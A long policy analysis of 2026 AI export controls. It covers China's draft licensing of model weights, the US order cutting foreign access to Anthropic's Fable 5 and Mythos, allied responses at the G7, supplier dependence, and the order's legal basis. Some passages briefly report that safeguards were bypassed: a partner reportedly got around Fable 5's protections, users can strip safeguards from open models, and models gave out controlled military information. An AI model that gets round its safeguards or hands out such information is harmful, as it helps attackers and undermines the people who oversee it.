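### How Beijing arrived at the draft

Officials had considered going further. Gradient Flow's July newsletter summary, *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, describes closed-door talks since June about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The commerce ministry led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models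 inside China.

For public releases, the October draft is close to the lighter end of that range. Companies seem to have influenced it. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI items after the first version and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. The companies still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

Gradient Flow advised in July against assuming that Chinese developers would keep publishing every new model immediately and worldwide. That advice remains sensible after the draft, because a developer may keep a model closed for commercial reasons, and officials can change how they handle licences without banning anything.

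The existing catalogue can affect even a company that sells only a service, as an earlier case shows. Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, came from a Beijing start-up that later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company. In spring 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked the sale.

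Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), a web digest, reports that the agency cited the technology catalogue along with rules on foreign investment and data exports. The agency found that developers in China had created the core technology and that the Singapore company had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates. It is unclear whether officials could have stopped the deal using the catalogue alone.

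Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, so the technology at stake was the software and expertise around those models, not frontier weights. Under the October announcement, a company holding listed technology has to register before a foreign buyer takes control, which would give officials earlier warning of a similar deal. Founders and investors may respond by moving abroad before they have developed much in China.

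### The American control on closed weights

The United States also restricted exports of closed model weights but exempted published ones. In the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Commerce Department created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that China later chose for one of its tests. Exporters of these weights needed a licence, with exceptions for some companies based in partner countries.

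The control could also cover weights that a foreign company produced on American-designed chips (Caixin Global, 2025). Officials exempted open models because they judged that the economic and social benefits outweighed the threat. A Chinese developer could therefore have needed American permission to send the weights of a large closed model to a customer abroad, but not to publish them.

That exemption mattered little at the time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models then available, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. The exemption would have mattered more by July 2026, when an open model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world. The Commerce Department had also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. If officials had measured power by rankings like Artificial Analysis's, the release of Kimi K3 would have exempted nearly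 every closed model except the two ranked above it.

None of this was tested in practice, because the Trump administration did not enforce the rule and removed 4E091 in November 2026. American developers already had strong commercial reasons to guard their best weights, so the removal probably changed little for them. It mattered more for foreign customers that want to run a closed model on their own machines, because they face one fewer legal obstacle.

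The US government has no general licence requirement for weights, but it can still impose one on a named company with little notice. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic relied at least partly on the separate rule about military-intelligence users, which the November change left in place. China's draft, by contrast, would set out a public list and thresholds that companies can read in advance.

### What export controls can do about open weights

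A government can block or delay a release. After a release, it can still control what the company has kept back, such as training data, code and engineers' help. It can also restrict the chips that foreigners need to run the model, which matters for a model as large as K3 but hardly at all for one small enough to run on a laptop.

A producing country is unlikely to keep published weights from any one country, since a user elsewhere can download them and pass them on. It also can't stop a developer in another producing country from publishing a model that is just as good.

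The objection to the June order on Fable 5 was that users could get similar help elsewhere, and it applies here too. If American officials had blocked an American open model equal to K3 in August 2026, foreigners would have downloaded K3 instead, and the order would only have given Moonshot more users. Blocking a model clearly better than K3 would have delayed foreign access to that level of capability until another developer published an equal model. Officials who want to justify such an order should first estimate how long the delay would last.

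This also limits what either producer can do alone. As long as China automatically licenses new public releases, an American ban would protect only the capabilities that Chinese open models lack. If China later kept its best models at home, American restrictions would become more effective, and American developers would have a better chance of winning over users of Chinese models. The two governments could gain some security by agreeing on a threshold above which neither allows publication, but each would have to trust the other to catch violations by its own companies.

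### The argument over open release

Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness helps governments manage risk. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so universities and smaller governments can look for dangers themselves if they have the weights. On this view, a country doesn't need to lead in AI to judge whether a model is safe.

That is a good argument for letting outsiders examine models, but a weaker one for publishing every model. A tester who finds a serious flaw in a hosted model can report it, and the supplier can fix it for everyone. If the weights are published, attackers can also use the report to exploit copies that nobody will update. Developers could give trusted testers deeper access without a public release, but the testers would then depend on the developer's permission, which Yuyuan Tantian objects to.

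Supporters of open weights also worry about concentrated power. Xinhua argues that closed development leaves a few companies and countries in control of AI's benefits and risks, while open models give poorer countries advanced tools at low cost. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in promoting Chinese models, but American officials made a related judgement when they exempted open weights in 2025. A university that cannot afford 20 H200s can still benefit, because several companies can host the same open model and compete for the university's business.

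Critics answer that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish even if many people would benefit. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its supplier can't see how they use it. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not to restrict them yet. That advice came before Mythos, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. An open model with similar skill would test the critics' concern.

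China's draft allows for a refusal in such a case. A general-purpose model that is good at programming may also be good at finding software flaws, which is a restricted technology, or at writing malicious code, which is a prohibited one. If officials classified a new model as prohibited technology, its developer could not count on an automatic licence, even under a generally open policy. The ministries have not publicly explained how they would classify a model that can do all three.

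One compromise is to sell the service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with K3, but waited only ten days. A wait of several months would give outside testers longer to find problems and defenders longer to fix their systems, and the developer would be the only seller of the model during that time. A government could make such a delay a condition of the export licence. The delay would do less good if a rival published a similar model in the meantime, and the developer might then ask to release its own early.

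## The case for dependable access, and how easily importing countries can switch supplier

For an importing country, how long access will last can matter more than how good the model is. A hospital that drafts discharge letters with a model, or a bank that screens payments with one, retrains its staff, rewrites its software and eventually retires the old system. After that, anyone who can switch the model off can disrupt the hospital or the bank, and may win concessions just by threatening to do so. Governments and companies in importing countries therefore want access that a foreign government cannot suddenly end, or a fallback if it does.

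The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that Washington could cut off access to frontier AI and would do so even to allies. It was a mild test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and the order did not name Anthropic's older models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports the British MP Al Carns's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, but few hospitals can have come to rely on it in that time. The same order against a model that a health service had used for two years would do far more harm.

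### What officials said

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the argument nine days before the order, when the Commission published measures to build up European chips, cloud services and AI. She said Europe could not depend on others for "the technologies that keep our hospitals running". After the shutdown, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

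Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was gentler towards Washington. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters in Ireland, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). In Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026). Ten days earlier his government had promised to treat AI as critical infrastructure on a par with energy and defence (Djuric, *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, 2026).

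Carney blamed "over-reliance on certain models", which is fairly easy to remedy. The June order covered one company, so a customer who also had a working account with OpenAI or Google could have switched that evening. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and the two risks are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. But if the risk is a 5% chance of an American order covering every American developer, it stays at 5% no matter how many of them the country uses.

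India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told leaders at the G7 summit in June that access to frontier models should be "broad and inclusive" because nobody is safe in cyberspace unless every country is. In the full remarks, published on his office's website, PMINDIA, he also said that democracies should have the models to protect their critical systems, a test that would leave out many poorer countries.

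Low-income countries often worry that they will never get dependable access. In April 2025, a year before the shutdown, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda told an AI summit in Kigali that Africa must not be left behind, "once again playing catch-up". A guarantee against sudden cut-offs would do little for a ministry that cannot pay for the service or connect to it reliably.

The Japanese developer Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

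### What the allies asked for at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption to restore British citizens' and companies' access to both models. An unnamed American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet Human Events. The official's logic is sound if officials feared the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, though the bypass would work equally well from inside the United States.

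Other delegations made a narrower request. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports, citing three diplomatic sources, that leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners". Delegates raised the idea mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies. A trusted country could decide for itself which of its hospitals and banks got access, but if the partners were companies, Washington could withdraw permission from any one of them. Supporters said wider access would let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. No European bank had Mythos then, although security experts thought it could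 greatly strengthen attacks on banks.

On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller developers. Von der Leyen said it was "in our mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best models safely, The National (2026) reported. She added that the two sides had complementary strengths, politely implying that America buys from Europe too. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said afterwards that he had pleaded forcefully for the United States to share its models. He called the order a "strictly nationalist" response to a real danger, according to Newsday (2026), and warned that American developers would lose value if access could be switched on and off.

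Accounts of the summit differ on whether the leaders and companies discussed the order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, states that they did not. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Macron and the three diplomats, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto also lists access to frontier models among the session's subjects.

The allies got very little from the G7 meeting. Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, but none on access to models (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). The leaders did ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind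 proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada welcomed the proposal, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports no binding outcome.

Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, but the organisations that then gained access to Mythos 5 were American. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance meant to counter China, but none of them had received an exemption for being members. Everyone regained access to Fable 5 at the same time when the order ended, so the allies never found out whether their status would have restored their access sooner.

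Macron promised a platform for democracies to set common standards, and ministers were to finish the work in September. G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, and their chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that a specialist high-level group was by then one option.

### Six ways to make access more dependable

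Importers' requests differ in who would have to agree to them and how much they would have helped in June. The right-hand column is inferred from how the order worked.

| Request | Who must agree | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut-off | Producing government | Time to move work to another model |
| Continuity for existing users | Producing government | Current customers keep the service while new sign-ups stop |
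| Equal treatment of allies | Producing government | Allied users lose access only when Americans do |
| Contractual guarantees | Supplier | Perhaps compensation or a lawsuit, but no service |
| Locally held weights | Supplier, and its government if a licence applies | The copy keeps working |
| Domestic models | Nobody abroad, except chip suppliers | No interruption, but a weaker model |

Advance notice is the most modest request importing countries can make. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), which an advisory body published three days after the order, objects that Washington acted unilaterally and without warning. It cites the software company Adobe's move in October 2019 to cut off customers in Venezuela to comply with American sanctions. Adobe gave those customers about three weeks to save their files, then obtained an American licence to continue serving them.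 Three weeks would be enough for most organisations to change models. Officials will not give that much notice if they believe an attack is hours away, but they could if they are worried about competition or slower kinds of misuse.

Continuity and equal treatment would constrain the producing government more, because they would remain in force during an emergency. But equal treatment does not protect an ally when Washington withdraws the model from everybody, as it in effect did in June. Continuity covers only existing users, so a hospital that signs up a week too late has no protection.

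A contract binds the supplier, but the supplier must obey its own government first. RUSI notes that after President Trump announced his wide-ranging tariffs in April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their services. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it lost in court. The second promise is more useful, since a lawsuit could easily take longer than the eighteen days the June order lasted. No leading developer of closed models appears to have offered the same for its weights, and probably none will, for the same reasons that developers keep their weights in their home country.

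A data centre on a buyer's own soil does not secure access by itself, though many buyers assume it does. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that local hosting might help France bargain with Washington but would not stop an American supplier from switching off its service. Ahead of the G7 lunch, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said his company wanted to establish a global standard that "guarantees ownership of models, data, and local compute", ABC News reported. Cohere sells exactly that, so the statement also promoted its business, but he is right that the customer needs all three. If a customer owns only the machines or only the model, somebody else can still stop the service.

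### Where the computing power is

Very few countries could run a national AI service on their own machines today. Nolan quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. In early 2025, Epoch's survey of large AI computing clusters put about 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and came before the large Gulf projects, so the exact shares will have changed. Also in 2025, researchers at Oxford found that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres.

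Counting the data centres in an importing country also overstates how much computing capacity that country controls. An American company may own a data centre in Ireland or Malaysia and rent most of it to American customers. The French council says that, despite the large investments announced for France, French developers will still be short of computing capacity if American technology companies take most of what is built.

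The EU buys more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to Commission and Parliament figures. Its June package aims to triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years, which means growing by 17% to 25% a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to autumn 2026. Revenue and capacity are different measures, but Europe could probably hit its target and still have a smaller share of the world's computing power than it has now.

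The package relies on €422 billion of investment over ten years, and the Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from. Only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet the strictest sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the plan "very feeble". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain to spread the cost. Pooling would also make each partner depend on the others, though none of them has yet cut off a partner's access to AI.

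### How far behind the alternatives are

Changing from one hosted model to another can take a programmer an afternoon, because many suppliers accept requests in the same format. Checking that the replacement works well enough takes longer. A bank has to test the new model on its own cases, rewrite instructions that suited the old one and satisfy its regulator. EU law has required banks since January 2025 to keep exit plans for critical technology suppliers, so a European bank should have done some of this work in advance, though a town council or a small clinic probably has not.

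Open-weight models are the main fallback, and their general ability is close to that of closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six months. A ministry that lost access to its closed model on 3 December and switched to Kimi would therefore have gone back to roughly the standard of early September, or of early June if it refused Chinese models on security grounds and used Ergo.

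Neither step back would matter much for translating letters or summarising case files. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that a gap of a few percentage points may not justify the expense of an all-out race, and that Europe could build smaller models that need less electricity. Her argument holds for ordinary office tasks, which probably make up most of what a government does with AI.

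Open models are a weaker fallback for defending networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI measured a gap about twice as long as Raschka's. RUSI likewise finds that open models have narrowed the gap on cyber tests, but that closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. A defender whose model is half a year behind may miss flaws that an attacker can find by using a stolen or borrowed account to reach a newer one. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the gap between an importer's fallback and the best US model is longer than three months.

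### Conflicting figures on the use of Chinese models

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one account. A study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found much lower shares for Chinese open models, which averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over the year to November 2025 and came close to 30% in their best weeks.

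The two figures cover different periods and are shares of different totals. If the top models carry half of all traffic, Chinese models' 61% share of that half is about 30% of the total, plus whatever lower-ranked Chinese models carry. Use of Chinese models has clearly grown, but they have "a majority" only among the top models on one service. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they signed up to be able to switch easily. Its data exclude the hundreds of millions of people who open ChatGPT or Claude directly, and Africa and South America together accounted for under 2% of spending in its study, so it is a poor guide to what a Kenyan ministry or a Brazilian bank uses.

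Downloads give a different picture again. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. But downloads don't reliably measure use, because one company can download the same model thousands of times through automated tests while another downloads it once and serves a million people. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted more than 125 million downloads of DeepSeek's app, which topped the charts in 140 markets in the weeks after its release. Those downloads show that people tried the app, but are little guide to how many kept using it.

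Microsoft's January 2026 estimates are more helpful on switching. They put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where American companies restrict their services or do not offer them, and in the low single digits in North America and Western Europe. Microsoft sells a rival service and had to infer these shares from partial data, but the difference is very large. People who cannot get American models for years do turn to Chinese ones, but these estimates don't show whether people who lost one American model for eighteen days did the same.

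### Announcements and actual switching after the June order

Rivals responded to the order almost at once. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promised customers access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both models, along with Sakana's Fugu Ultra, as responses to American policy and write that "none of this was coincidence".

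That can be true only of the timing and the marketing. Models take a long time to train, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready when Lutnick signed his letter. The two authors also mention that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think build on Qwen. Both projects had chosen Qwen by the end of 2025, before any American government had withdrawn a model from foreigners. Their developers presumably liked its price, quality and permissive licence.

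India also proposed a $5 billion fund for its own AI, and the British company Cosine began recruiting BT, HSBC and BAE Systems to build a national frontier model, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. These plans are evidence of political will, but India's fund, proposed in June, could not have produced a competitive model by December and may never produce one.

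Firmer cases of switching exist, but they mostly concern other products or began earlier. Nolan reports that the European Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public bodies off Microsoft. France's domestic intelligence service decided to replace the American company Palantir with the French supplier ChapsVision, but the contract is for data-analysis software, and Palantir does not make frontier models.

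To measure the order's effect, a researcher would need Anthropic's data to compare its foreign customers with similar American ones before and after June. American customers lost the models for the same eighteen days but had less reason to fear it happening again, so a larger drop among foreign customers would be good evidence of an effect. Without that comparison, price is a serious rival explanation. Airbnb, which does not risk losing service to an American export ban, said in October 2025 that it relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast and cheap.

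Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) sensibly argues that Chinese models can win customers by being "useful, available and widely adopted" without being the best. On that view, the June order's main effect would come slowly, as buyers already tempted by the price of Chinese models gained another reason to switch.

### American satellites after 1999

The closest historical test is the fifteen years in which the United States controlled commercial communications satellites as munitions. In 1998 two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, were accused of helping China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. Congress responded by moving these satellites onto the munitions list, and from March 1999 the State Department had to license their export even to close allies. A European satellite with a single controlled American part fell under the same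 rules. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's less restrictive system in November 2014.

American makers lost ground over those years, by every estimate. A 2006 analysis in *The Space Review* put their share of the commercial market at an average of 83% before the change and 50% just after it. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, calculated that the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, and that the controls cost manufacturers $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. In a Commerce Department survey for a 2014 study, companies estimated that they lost between $1 billion and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. That is $250 million to $500 million a year, compared with roughly $2 billion a year in the trade group's estimate.

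Some buyers did leave because of the rules. Thales Alenia Space, a French and Italian company, designed a satellite without controlled American parts and sold it as free of the American regulations. China could not buy from Boeing or Loral, so it bought from Thales and launched one of these satellites, Chinasat 6B, on its own rocket in 2007. American investigators found that the claim was wrong because a supplier, Aeroflex, had misclassified some of the components, and Thales dropped the product in 2013. An AI model "without the risk of export controls" could also depend on parts that a foreign government can restrict. Rio's model is built on a Chinese one, and most models outside China run on American-designed chips.

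The market-share studies cannshow how much of the decline the controls caused. The trade group's comparison begins in 1995, four years before the rules changed. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut orders everywhere, and European manufacturers were merging and improving at the same time. Customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a single contract could move a country's share by five percentage points. Companies that wanted looser rules supplied the estimates of lost sales. The Californian maker Space Systems/Loral won many foreign orders in the late 2000s while the controls were still in force, which suggests that a good enough product could sell despite the paperwork.

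Nigeria's experience supports both sides of the argument. It ordered its first communications satellite from China in 2004, and the satellite failed in orbit about eighteen months after its launch in 2007. China supplied a replacement in 2011. Chinese financing probably explains the choice better than American export rules do. Still, a lower-income country found a supplier outside the West, though it accepted a less proven product and waited three years for a working replacement.

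AI buyers can switch much faster than satellite buyers, who wait two or three years for delivery and then use the product for fifteen. A developer can send its requests to another hosted model today and switch back next week. The satellite case is therefore a better guide to chips and data centres, where a buyer's choice also lasts for years, than to hosted models. But Washington has a larger advantage in AI than it had in satellites, because satellite buyers who disliked American rules could turn to experienced European manufacturers, while buyers of advanced chips have almost no suppliers outside the American system.

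### The producers' reply

Defenders of American restrictions can accept most of this and still conclude that importers will stay with American suppliers. Open models are nearly as good as the restricted ones at routine work, where a cut-off would do limited damage. They are furthest behind in cyber defence, where losing access would be most harmful. Almost no importer can replace American-designed chips in large numbers. Even a national model needs those chips, so the November 2026 licence rule could matter more to Brazil than any order about Claude.

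Chinese supply may not be dependable either. Beijing's October draft would require licences for the largest new open models, and although officials promise to grant these automatically, they could stop doing so. An importer that replaces Claude with Kimi still depends on a foreign government. Gomez told the G7 that democracies should aim to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the best, so that they would not have to choose between the United States and China.

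The importers' best answer comes from Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who told Nolan that acting alone may raise American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. The satellite figures are consistent with his view but cannot prove it. If he is right, each use of the power makes the next one less effective, and officials should save it for emergencies.

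Importers can also protect themselves cheaply against a cut-off by either government. A health ministry that keeps a current copy of a good open model on chips it already owns, and rehearses switching to it once a year, could keep its clinics running. Its network defenders would be worse off, because they would be using a model about half a year old, possibly against attackers who had found a way to use a newer one.

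## Whether the law permits these restrictions

A company that loses access to American AI can sue in an American court and argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them. A foreign government that loses access can bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit export restrictions on goods. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic is the best test of American law so far, because officials applied powers written for equipment, blueprints and computer code to an online service.

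### The two grounds for the June letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In it, Lutnick cited two powers. The first is section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It authorises the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under the Act. It lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

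Congress did not limit the power over emerging technology to a few countries, so that power can support a wider ban than the military-intelligence rule can. But Congress told the executive branch to identify the technologies first, through a process that includes public notice and comment. BIS asked for comments in November 2018 on a list of candidates that included AI and machine learning, and officials could argue that this was enough. A critic would answer that a request for comments on a whole field, more than seven years earlier, did not identify two particular models. The military-intelligence rule requires no such process, but it covers only a short list of countries.

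Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which he wrote three days after the order and before the letter was public. He contrasted the framework with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he thought legally dubious.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

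Export law covers goods, software and technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A radar blueprint is technology because someone needs it to build the radar. It is harder to say what item Fable 5 is necessary for, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name one. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not originally refer to AI models.

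The weights are a much easier case. They are information, a computer needs them to run the model, and the Biden administration had already classified some of them as technology in 2025. But controlling only the weights would hardly have affected customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein notes that this would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

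The government's best answer is that some of the model's outputs are technology. If a user abroad receives working exploit code from the model, the supplier has sent abroad information that may be needed to develop or use a controlled cyber tool. Just Security argues that export law clearly covers such outputs, because the definitions depend on what the information does, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers for information that military export rules would probably control. Every model produced some in at least one category, even though the testers did not try to get around its safeguards. They did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate.

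On this theory, Anthropic would be the exporter because it decides who can use the model. It could still be liable if a user tricked the model into answering, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent.

Lutnick required a licence for the two models by name rather than for particular outputs, so the letter covered a Canadian's request to tidy up a spreadsheet as well as a request for exploit code. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that answers don't exist until someone asks for them, so it is odd to treat access to a model as the export of all its possible answers. Officials could fix part of this problem by writing a narrower letter that specifies which outputs it covers. Anthropic would then have to recognise those outputs as it produces them, though an expert can need hours to decide whether a single document is controlled.

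Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was already public, since section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published information and software. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, but it is probably weak for a hosted model. Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without publishing the weights, and a private reply to one customer is not a publication. The exclusion would better protect a developer that lets anyone download its weights.

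### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Even if a court accepts that Fable 5 is controlled technology, the government still has to show that Anthropic exports it when a foreigner types a question. For years BIS had told companies nearly the opposite in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions about how the rules apply.

- In 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network is a service, not an export.
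- In 2011 it applied the same reasoning to foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's systems. The company did not need deemed-export licences for them just because customers kept controlled data there.
- In 2014 it advised that letting customers use software online, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

All three opinions were still on the BIS website after the June order, according to Mayer Brown, and companies have relied on them widely. Officials can fairly reply that each opinion answered one company's question about one set of facts, years before anyone could rent a model that writes exploit code. An agency is also allowed to change its position. But a company that had followed the published advice could reasonably complain that BIS changed it in a confidential letter, with as little as 90 minutes' notice.

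The wording of the regulations is a bigger obstacle than the opinions. A deemed export inside the United States requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because the person has not learned the underlying technology. A Fable 5 customer never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

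The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government will rely on the risk of distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using on Claude. The essay finds a close comparison in ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, the version a computer runs, to something like the human-readable source code. Yet BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. If that laborious route does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation probably should not either.

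The distillation argument also applies to too few people. Distilling a model takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it gives very little reason to restrict a doctor in Toronto who asks a dozen questions a day.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The 2018 Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, and the bill would add remote access. A foreigner could then need a licence to use a controlled item over the internet from a different location than the item, if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

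Critics of the June order ask why Congress would take up a bill on remote access if BIS already had the power to restrict it. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that export controls currently "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

Other supporters were more careful. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said only that the laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) similarly says that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address it. The government can use this wording to argue that Congress wanted to remove a doubt and did not concede that the power was missing. Courts are wary of reading much into a bill that has not become law, since members may vote for the same text for different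 reasons. The bill is therefore decent evidence of how lawmakers understood the law in January, but it does not settle what Congress meant in 2018.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access by "a foreign person", without limiting it to particular countries. Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting American chips, and Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined it as access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the bill's actual text, a future Secretary could make the required finding and cut off the whole world with much less legal doubt than in June.

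The bill would require Commerce to brief two congressional committees on regulations it planned to issue, covering the risk, the remedy and the likely economic effects, but Commerce would not need their approval. An is-informed letter may not count as a regulation, so officials might be able to send one without briefing anyone.

McCormick introduced the Senate version in December 2025 with fellow Republican Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill's last recorded step is its referral to the Senate Banking Committee. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three China-focused export measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), but the Remote Access Security Act does not seem to have been one of them.

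BIS restricted chip rentals in November without waiting for Congress. The rule requires licences for chips bound for particular data centres. This has a stronger legal basis than restricting access to hosted models, because a chip is plainly a controlled item and has to be shipped, while a hosted model is not shipped to its users.

### Whether a rule about China and Russia can support a worldwide ban

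Lutnick restricted all foreigners under a rule about a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would help.

Officials have a better answer than the mismatch suggests, because the rule is about the risk of diversion, in which an item goes to a harmless buyer and ends up with a harmful one. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Canada in minutes, or borrow one. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, a ban limited to Russian addresses would have stopped almost nobody who was trying to hide.

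That answer depends on the facts about Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that the safeguards were not good enough to stop dangerous answers reaching anyone. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown a way around the safeguards, and he called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about. A judge who believed Sacks might tolerate a very broad order for a few days, but one who believed Anthropic would have trouble finding the "unacceptable risk" that the rule requires.

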